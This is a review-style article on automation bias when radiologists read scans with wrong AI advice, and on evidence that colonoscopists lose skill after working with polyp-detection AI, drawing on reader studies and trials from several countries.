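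Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most chest X-rays should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also argue for separate roles, including letting AI handle some cases entirely. But they want pilot programmes in hospitals first, and do not think full automation is the best approach.

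The main objection is that developers have the fewest cases of the rarest tumours on which to test a model. The brain tumour model outlined the area of uptake acceptably in 93 of 100 patients with meningioma, a common and usually benign tumour, but in only 9 of 20 children, the smallest group in the test. A good overall score can hide such failures. Suppose a model is right on 85% of common tumours and 40% of rare ones, while a radiologist is right on 75% of each. If 2% of tumours are rare, the model scores 84% overall, nine points above the radiologist, but patients with rare tumours would be much worse off relying on it.

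Asking a radiologist only when the model is uncertain may not catch the model's errors. In the brain tumour experiment, the model's confidence score was 10 out of 10 for every wrong answer, slightly higher than its average for correct ones. The radiologists also made errors on rare types, and a general radiologist might do worse than the model on some of them. The case against model-first reading is therefore strongest for tumour types on which nobody has compared the model with general radiologists.

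Berger and colleagues propose an alternative in which a person and a model judge each case independently, and a second person makes the decision when they disagree. Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the model's advice. It needed the second person in 22–49% of cases. For rare tumours, that person could be a subspecialist, but no one would check a sarcoma that both the general radiologist and the model had called benign.

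The second person accepted correct AI answers more often than people receiving advice did, but also accepted more wrong ones. At the published rates, the method is better only if the model is right in at least 47% of disagreements. A model could easily fall below that on tumours that were rare in its training data.

A hospital that worries most about missed cancers could refer a patient whenever either the radiologist or the model suspects cancer. In the intussusception study, that rule would have found at least 40 of the 49 cases, far more than any aided reader did. It would also have kept all 20 of the model's false alarms. False alarms could be overwhelming for rare tumours, as they would be with Li and colleagues' model.

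## Mammograms and brain artery scans read with wrong AI advice

Radiologists lose some of the benefit of AI when they reject correct advice, but accepting wrong advice can make them less accurate than they were without AI. A good model makes few mistakes, so a radiologist might have to read hundreds of scans before seeing enough mistakes for researchers to study. Researchers therefore deliberately include wrong advice, either by making up the AI's answers or by choosing cases that a real product got wrong. Most of these experiments use mammograms, brain artery scans or ordinary X-rays, and very few of their cases are rare tumours.

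### An invented AI for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, on which a higher category means a stronger suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

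| Readers | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups did about equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but still in fewer than half the cases. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

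A wrong category does not always mean a wrong decision about the patient. In a related mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) treated categories 1 and 2 as clinically interchangeable. So the 19.8% figure does not mean that inexperienced readers would have missed four in five cancers.

The invented AI was wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, probably far more often than a product in use would be. This high error rate did not directly inflate the effect, because the right-hand column counts only cases with wrong suggestions. It may have reduced the effect, since readers who notice several mistakes tend to become more careful.

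The ten correct suggestions at the start had the opposite effect. An AI that was right 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of getting the first ten cases right, so the readers had good reason to think this one was better than it was. The opening run is fairly realistic, because radiologists who have used a reliable product for months would trust it in a similar way. The sudden large drop in accuracy afterwards is less realistic, although something similar could happen when a model that does well on common tumours is used on a rare one.

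The biggest weakness is that the radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion. If the inexperienced readers would have been right 75% of the time on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 55 percentage points and correct advice raised it by five. If they would have been right 50% of the time, wrong advice lowered it by 30 points and correct advice raised it by 30. The published results are consistent with both possibilities. Sánchez treats evidence from simulated reading experiments like this one as a reason for further research, not as a demonstrated effect.

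### False alarms on brain artery scans

An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery, which can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested how radiologists respond when a commercial AI product marks an aneurysm that isn't there. Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, they had every radiologist read every scan both with and without AI.

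Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries twice, at least four weeks apart, with AI help on half the scans each time. The AI gave a false alarm on ten of the scans, usually by marking a loop in an artery or a harmless widening where a branch begins. Before the first session, the researchers showed the radiologists five examples in which the AI had been right and told them to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself.

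Each group of three readers gave 30 ratings at the places with false alarms. The table shows in how many ratings the readers judged an aneurysm certainly absent, and how many follow-up MRI scans they recommended.

| Readers | "Certainly absent", alone → with AI | Follow-up MRI, alone → with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainees with 6–12 months of neuroradiology | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 |
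| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 |

The trainees' share of "certainly absent" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the neuroradiologists' share did not change. The qualified radiologists, who had two to three years of experience in neuroradiology, are the closest of the three groups to general radiologists. Their ratings moved slightly towards the AI, but the change was not statistically significant. With three readers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

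The AI also raised the trainees' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, so between them they found 11 more aneurysms. In this set of scans, they recommended about one unnecessary MRI for each extra aneurysm. The ratio would be much worse in ordinary practice because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm. Only one AI alarm in ten would then be correct, given the sensitivity of 91.2% and specificity of 83.5% that Kim and colleagues take from earlier research.

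Some readers had reasons to follow the AI even when they disagreed with it. Two said they would feel obliged to recommend follow-up of an AI finding they doubted, because of the legal risk. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. In a hospital, even an expert who recognises a false alarm might therefore order the extra scan.

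Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers in their study assumed the makers had tuned the product to miss very little, so they worried less about misses.

### Cancers that the AI misses

A missed cancer is the more dangerous mistake, and experience protects less against it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave 60 mammograms to ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The researchers chose the cases so that the product's mistakes included 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

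For the 14 cancers that the product missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (ten cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

The same readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 cancer-free cases that the product had marked, so its false alarms did not mislead them. The product gives each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly wanted to recall the woman when they read the mammogram alone, but only two did when they saw the marks.

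This difference makes sense because a false alarm points to a place on the scan, which an expert can examine and reject. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check, and expertise helps only if the reader keeps searching as carefully as before. Eye-tracking showed that readers searched slightly less actively, with 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers the AI missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. That change seems too small to explain the large fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

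Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found the same problem on chest X-rays. Five radiologists decided whether each of 90 patients needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. An invented AI called four of the cancers normal and eight of the healthy patients abnormal. The radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time without AI and 33.0% with it. They recommended unnecessary CT scans for the eight healthy patients 51.4% of the time without AI and 86.0% with it. The figures for missed cancers rest on only 20 readings per session, but the increase was statistically significant.

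A general radiologist who accepted a false reassurance of this kind could send a patient with a sarcoma home.

### Students and radiographers

Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of the arm and hand. The participants first answered without the AI, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, and finally saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was a real system but performed badly on these patients, getting 12 of 21 examinations right.

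| Participants | Accuracy when the AI was right, alone → after all AI feedback | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, alone → after all AI feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, students lost more than twice as much accuracy as radiographers. The students also reported changing their minds more often. Yet both groups ignored much of the bad advice and were more accurate overall with the AI, even though it was wrong 43% of the time.

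The absolute accuracies are weak evidence of how accurately radiographers read examinations at work. Each participant read only three, often on a phone, and had to choose between abnormal and normal, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

### How often the AI can be wrong and still help

Whether AI helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and on how readers respond to its mistakes. Let R be a reader's accuracy when the advice is right, W their accuracy when it is wrong, and U their accuracy unaided. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, then:

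Accuracy with AI = (1 − e) × R + e × W

This is the same as R − e × (R − W). It is higher than U only while:

e < (R − U) ÷ (R − W)

As an invented example, suppose a reader is right 90% of the time with right advice, 20% with wrong advice and 60% unaided. The limit on the AI's error rate is then (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 43%. Above that, the reader would do better without the AI.

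Li and colleagues' bone tumour model had an error rate of 62.4% on giant cell tumours at new hospitals, well above that limit. The imaginary reader's accuracy on these tumours would fall from 60% to 46%. The model's error rate across all tumours in that test was about 29%, so a hospital that looked only at the overall figure would expect the AI to help. Hospitals need to check the limit separately for each kind of tumour, using that tumour's values of R, W and U.

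If a reader ignores the AI, R, W and U are equal, and the AI's error rate makes no difference. If a reader copies every answer, R is 100% and W is 0%, so the limit on the AI's error rate is 100% − U, and the AI has to be more accurate than the reader to help. The Belgian general radiologists in the study by Vanhoenacker and colleagues correctly judged whether a soft tissue tumour was malignant in 83% of cases. Copying an AI would have made them more accurate only if it was wrong in fewer than 17% of cases. They named the exact type of fewer than half the malignant tumours, so a much less accurate AI could have helped them with that.

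By the same calculation, at an AI error rate of 30%, inexperienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment averaged about 62% accuracy with the invented AI, and very experienced readers about 71%. The AI helped each group only if its readers would have scored lower than that alone.

Two other mammography experiments allow a rough estimate of the limit. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 92 radiologists rate 15 mammograms, one breast at a time, with AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They had to click to see each suggestion, and were right 61% of the time when they did not.

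AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes the second experiment, from Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heat maps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. With the unchanged recommendations and heat maps, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 90.1%. When the radiologists read first and then saw a changed recommendation with a heat map, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 17.2% of cases.

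Without AI, readers may do better or worse on the cases the AI gets wrong than on the cases it gets right. The limit is then the gain from right advice divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from wrong advice. This matches the first formula when U is the same for both kinds of case.

| Readers | Gain when the AI is right (points) | Loss when it is wrong (points) | Highest error rate at which AI helps | Actual error rate |
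| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student radiographers | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% | 43% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 | 4.3 | 77% | 43% |
| 92 radiologists, mammograms | about 17 | about 33 | about 34% | 27% |
| Milan breast radiologists, with heat maps | 3.9 | about 17 | about 18% | 30% |

The third row is the least certain because the radiologists chose when to look at the suggestion and may have skipped it in easy cases. If they did, their unaided accuracy on the remaining cases was lower than 61%, and the limit is higher. The Milan radiologists have the lowest limit mainly because they were already right 86% of the time and had little room to improve.

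All these calculations treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital that cares more about missed cancers should repeat the calculation for only the patients who have cancer, using the AI's miss rate instead of its error rate.

### Explanations that persuade

Language models explain their answers, and a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the chest imaging experiment that AuntMinnie reported in 2026, ten readers interpreted 100 cases with one of two language models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o worked from the images alone and was right in 27%, which gave the researchers many wrong answers to study.

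With higher-quality explanations, the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion fell by about 20%, but the odds of accepting a wrong one rose by about 70%. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, even after the researchers allowed for other factors such as the quality of the explanation. The readers' confidence reduced those odds by about 20%.

General radiologists would have less of this protection when reading a rare tumour, because they have seldom seen one. They would have even less if working with AI reduced their skill at reading scans without it.

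Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested different kinds of explanation on 101 American radiologists, 57 of whom listed general radiology among their specialties. This makes the group the most relevant set of readers in any of these experiments. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 teaching cases from a medical journal, either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

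| Output | Model correct | Readers' accuracy compared with the unaided group | Wrong diagnoses that readers shared with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order, each with a short justification | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

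The last column shows how often the readers' diagnosis matched the model's when the model was wrong. For the list, the researchers counted only its first diagnosis. Readers with the list were at least twice as likely to give the model's wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's mistakes. The last column gives little support for this, because readers followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the benefit came from the model itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Among cases that the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format had no significant benefit.

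These percentages are also based on very few mistakes by the model, which was wrong in four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. The wrong cases differed between formats. Some readers would have made the same mistakes without advice.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have tried several ways to stop readers from following wrong advice. The first three rows of the table come from the Milan experiment and show the share of changed recommendations that misled the readers.

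| Remedy | Without it → with it |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the scan before seeing the AI's advice | 36.1% → 33.9% misled |
| Heat map, AI's advice first | 36.1% → 17.8% misled |
| Heat map, own reading first | 33.9% → 17.2% misled |
| Box around the AI's finding (Bernstein and colleagues) | 33.0% → 20.7% of cancers missed |
| Telling readers that the AI result will not stay on file (Bernstein and colleagues) | 86.0% → 80.5% false alarms |
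| Heat map, with or without further details (Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues) | No significant difference |
| Video about the pitfalls of AI (Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues) | No significant difference |

The remedy experts recommend most readily is for radiologists to read the images themselves before seeing the AI's advice, but in Milan this made almost no difference. The gap between 36.1% and 33.9% is four cases out of 180. The two figures also measure slightly different things. When the advice came first, the count included readers who agreed with wrong advice but might have made the same mistake alone. When it came second, the researchers counted only readers who gave up a correct answer. If anything, this should have made reading first look better than it was.

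Radiologists who form a view before seeing the AI's advice may be harder to mislead, but they may also benefit less when the advice is correct. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a view, but hardly at all if they saw them afterwards.

A heat map could expose a mistake by showing that the AI had relied on the wrong part of the image. In the Milan study, readers were misled half as often when they had heat maps, and the least experienced readers benefited most. But the heat maps came in the third and last round, after the readers had seen the same mammograms twice and may have learned to distrust the AI. Bernstein and colleagues also left the box around the area flagged by the AI until last.

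Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning radiologists to see suggestions alone, with a heat map, or with a heat map and a chart of the features behind each suggestion. The readers opened most of the heat maps, but error rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The 92 radiologists were split between this experiment and the one on videos, so the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. On X-rays with an abnormality, the radiographers' average accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after they saw the heat map alone, and recovered only when they saw the AI's diagnosis.

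A heat map or box is also of little use for the most dangerous mistake, when the AI misses a cancer and so marks nothing. However, Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed fewer cancers with boxes. They suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the X-rays without one.

**Displayed confidence.** After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed showing users the probability of each output, according to RSNA. This could help if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the radiography experiment, however, the AI was 99.3% confident that one abnormal examination was normal. All the participants saw the confidence figure with the diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether the figure made them more or less careful. The low suspicion scores may have helped the English screening readers dismiss false alarms, but that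 experiment also had no group without scores.

**Warnings and training.** In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study, radiologists watched videos about AI's strengths, its pitfalls or both, but none of the videos significantly changed how many mistakes they made. Longer training may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's errors.

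**Not keeping the AI result.** Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. When told it would not be kept, the radiologists' false alarm rate was slightly lower, by 5.5 percentage points. They also missed fewer cancers (26.7% compared with 33.0%), but this difference could be due to chance. Nobody can be sued in an experiment, so the effect in a hospital might be larger. Deleting the result would also make it harder to investigate mistakes later.

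### Wrong advice on rare tumours

In experiments, radiologists have received wrong AI advice on rare tumours only in scattered cases. In one case, from the chest imaging study, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, a rare and usually benign growth in the lining around the lung. The language model called it a synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and the researchers scored its explanation four out of five. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

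Spitzer and colleagues included the case of a woman with uveal melanoma, a rare eye cancer, that had spread to her liver and bones. In the list format, GPT-4 put metastatic carcinoma first and left melanoma out of its five diagnoses. With step-by-step reasoning, it gave the right answer. The published results combine this case with others, so they don't show how many radiologists the list misled.

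Shao and colleagues came closer to a proper test in their knee X-ray study, but they did not publish how the readers answered the eight cases the model got wrong.

In the two cases with details, the wrong advice would have done little harm if the radiologist only had to decide whether to refer the patient, because a suspected synovial sarcoma or metastatic carcinoma needs urgent investigation anyway. Wrong advice that a cancer is benign, such as "enchondroma" for a low-grade chondrosarcoma, is more dangerous. No experiment described here has measured how often general radiologists fail to refer patients with rare cancers after such advice.

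## Colonoscopists before and after working with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer over several years, so the doctor removes them. AI for colonoscopy analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

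Colonoscopy provides the most direct measurements of deskilling, mainly for practical reasons. Hospitals already track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, call it the most common marker of quality and report that each extra percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. Adenomas are common enough that a few hundred procedures give a usable rate. Staff can also keep working with the AI switched off.

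The detection rate is not the same as sensitivity, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. The rate falls if doctors look less carefully or if fewer of their patients have adenomas. Reader studies avoid this problem by having doctors read the same scans with and without AI.

### Fewer adenomas at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the AI was on for some days and off for others.

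The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the roughly three months before AI was introduced with those done on days without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

| | Before AI | After, on AI-off days | After, on AI-on days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
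| With at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the decline was real and lasted, these doctors' patients would, by the 3% rule, have about a 20% higher risk of later bowel cancer.

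That may be too pessimistic, because the doctors found as many of the dangerous growths as before. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy before working with AI and 0.063 after. They also found six cancers before and eight after. But these numbers are small, and the confidence interval for advanced adenomas doesn't rule out a fall of nearly half.

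The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. Excluding the centre with the largest drop, the combined rate at the other three fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the 19 doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, so the five women account for about two thirds of the decline.

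Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may have contributed to the falls at centres with high initial rates. A rate that is high partly by luck tends to be lower the next time. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others. It is a poor explanation for the overall fall, since the researchers did not choose the centres for their high rates.

### Patients, workload and season

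A change in the patients could have lowered the detection rate without any change in the doctors. After AI was introduced, the patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69.

The reason for the examination is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the researchers did not know it for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. In the Norwegian trial described below, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in 30% of those with symptoms. If the gap was similar in Poland, the share of surveillance patients would have had to fall by about 22 percentage points to explain the whole decline. The recorded share rose slightly, from 15.0% to 17.1%, so the fall would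 have to have been among patients whose reason was unknown. That seems unlikely, though several smaller differences could add up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) also thinks that some differences between the patients probably remain after adjustment.

Workload is another possible explanation, since tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived.

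But the doctors may not have been much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. These patients may have taken appointments that had previously gone to people coming for screening, whom the study did not count. The four centres also contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of the 795 procedures, and such similar totals would be unlikely if the researchers had counted every eligible patient over three months. They may have stopped at about 200 per centre, in which case the apparent rise does not measure workload.

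Some evidence also suggests that unaided detection does not decline over a busy day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (2026), an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found an unaided detection rate of 39.4% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones. With AI, the rate fell from 49.9% to 39.9%. These results weaken the workload explanation but do not rule it out, because fatigue over a day is different from fatigue over a winter.

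The comparison was also between autumn and winter. The season could have changed who came for an examination or how many staff were at work, but not how many people had adenomas, since these grow over years.

### AI-on days and AI-off days

Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later unaided patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. If the dates were random and nobody moved patients between days, patients examined on days without AI should have been similar to those examined on days with it. They could still have differed from the previous autumn's patients, with whom they must be compared to measure deskilling.

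Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same product raised the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, that gain would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. The actual rate on days when AI was in use was 25.3%.

So either the product helped these doctors much less than expected, or something lowered detection even when the AI was on. The doctors may have begun to search less carefully, or the patients that winter may have had fewer adenomas. A comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months would have helped separate these two explanations, but the study had none.

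Budzyń and colleagues also use these figures to question the many trials that compared colonoscopy with and without AI and credited the whole difference to AI. If doctors who are used to AI search less well without it, part of that difference comes from a worse control group. In Poland, AI looks helpful when AI-on days are compared with AI-off days, but not when they are compared with the months before AI was introduced. Zhou replies that this argument cannot be applied to the earlier trials without checking whether the doctors in their control groups had been using AI.

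### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to draw a box may search less actively without it, while still being able to recognise an adenoma.

Withdrawal times would have helped to test this, because a doctor who makes less effort may pull the camera out sooner. As Zhou points out, the study did not report them.

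van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a kinder interpretation that they call skill reallocation. When AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less attention on spotting and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. That is sensible as long as the AI is on. But if the Polish doctors had redirected their attention in this way, they might have been expected to find more advanced adenomas, and they did not. In their published reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

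### Three Norwegian clinics

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

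The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national endoscopy register already collects this figure, which does not require a laboratory result. The doctor estimates the polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
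| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

Most of the increase in the inexperienced doctors' detection rate by the last phase came from a change in who did the procedures. The group finished at 36.3%, apparently keeping more than half of its gain, but the three of its seven doctors who had started with the lowest rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's rate would still have been 35.8%. This is why the odds ratio, which allows for differences between doctors, is so close to 1.

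For the experienced doctors, the lower confidence limit is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. For the inexperienced doctors, it is 0.79, which would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a lasting drop of much more than five percentage points in either group, but it does not rule out a drop of two or three points.

Even these limits are a little optimistic, because the before-and-after odds ratios do not adjust for differences between patients. The researchers adjusted only comparisons that came close to statistical significance. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older (median 61 versus 56) and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% versus 26%). Both changes make polyps more likely and could hide a decline, although some of the shift in patients probably reflects the same change in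 who did the procedures.

The inexperienced doctors had also gained practice by the last phase, when their procedures took place an average of 17 months after those in the first. If they would have improved over that time without AI, an unchanged detection rate could mean that ordinary learning offset a loss of skill caused by AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, which makes this less likely. The experienced doctors are a better test of deskilling because they had less left to learn.

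### Why the two studies may disagree

Pedersen and colleagues think the difference arose because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided detection, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI mainly changes habits, the effect could be strong while doctors switch between working with and without AI, and fade once they stop using it. Comparing detection in the first few weeks after AI is removed with detection in later months would help test this.

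The two studies also counted different polyps. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian rate leaves out polyps under 5 mm, the ones AI is best at finding. Doctors who had come to rely on AI for tiny adenomas might miss more of them without it, and the Norwegian rate would not reflect this. This fits the Polish finding that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on the AI. Their detection rate did not rise when they had it, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the lack of deskilling in this group is only weak evidence that doctors who follow AI closely would keep their skills.

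The results may also be compatible. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside the Norwegian interval for experienced doctors, but the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. The data would fit a moderate decline in both countries, or no decline in Norway and a smaller decline in Poland than the headline figure.

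Both intervals may also be too narrow. The statistical models account for some doctors finding more than others, but apparently not for AI affecting some doctors more than others. With 19 doctors in one study and 13 in the other, a few doctors with unusual changes can strongly influence the result.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

A Japanese study is closer in design to the Polish one and found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors who worked both with and without AI from 2021 to 2023, at a hospital that installed it in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the study kept up a higher rate, and the others showed no significant change.

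The Japanese result counts against the explanation based on timing. If unaided detection falls whenever doctors use AI on their other patients, it should have fallen in Japan too. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could mask a loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes the result as robust evidence but notes that it came from a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly states that the Polish decline was greatest in less experienced doctors, when all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

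Henry and East (2026), in a letter to the journal titled *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. The Japanese team reported in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the doctors had found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. These cancers were 20.6 mm across on average, so the team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients had differed in some unmeasured way.

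The team's explanation is plausible, since doctors should rarely miss a growth that size, with or without AI. But if matching failed to balance the number of patients with cancer, it may also have failed to balance the number with adenomas. The study's main result, a stable detection rate, would then be weaker evidence that the doctors had kept their skill.

### Studies of radiologists

At least one study has examined this question in qualified general radiologists. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* used 980 chest CT scans that three senior radiologists had first reported before their department introduced AI. The researchers looked at how lung nodule detection changed after routine AI assistance stopped.

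The study had three readers, so one person's habits could explain a shift in either direction. Its baseline consists of ordinary clinical reports, and radiologists do not always mention a tiny nodule they have seen and judged harmless. Because lung nodules are common, the study measures a skill that general radiologists practise all the time, and it cannot show what happens to their ability to recognise a rare tumour.

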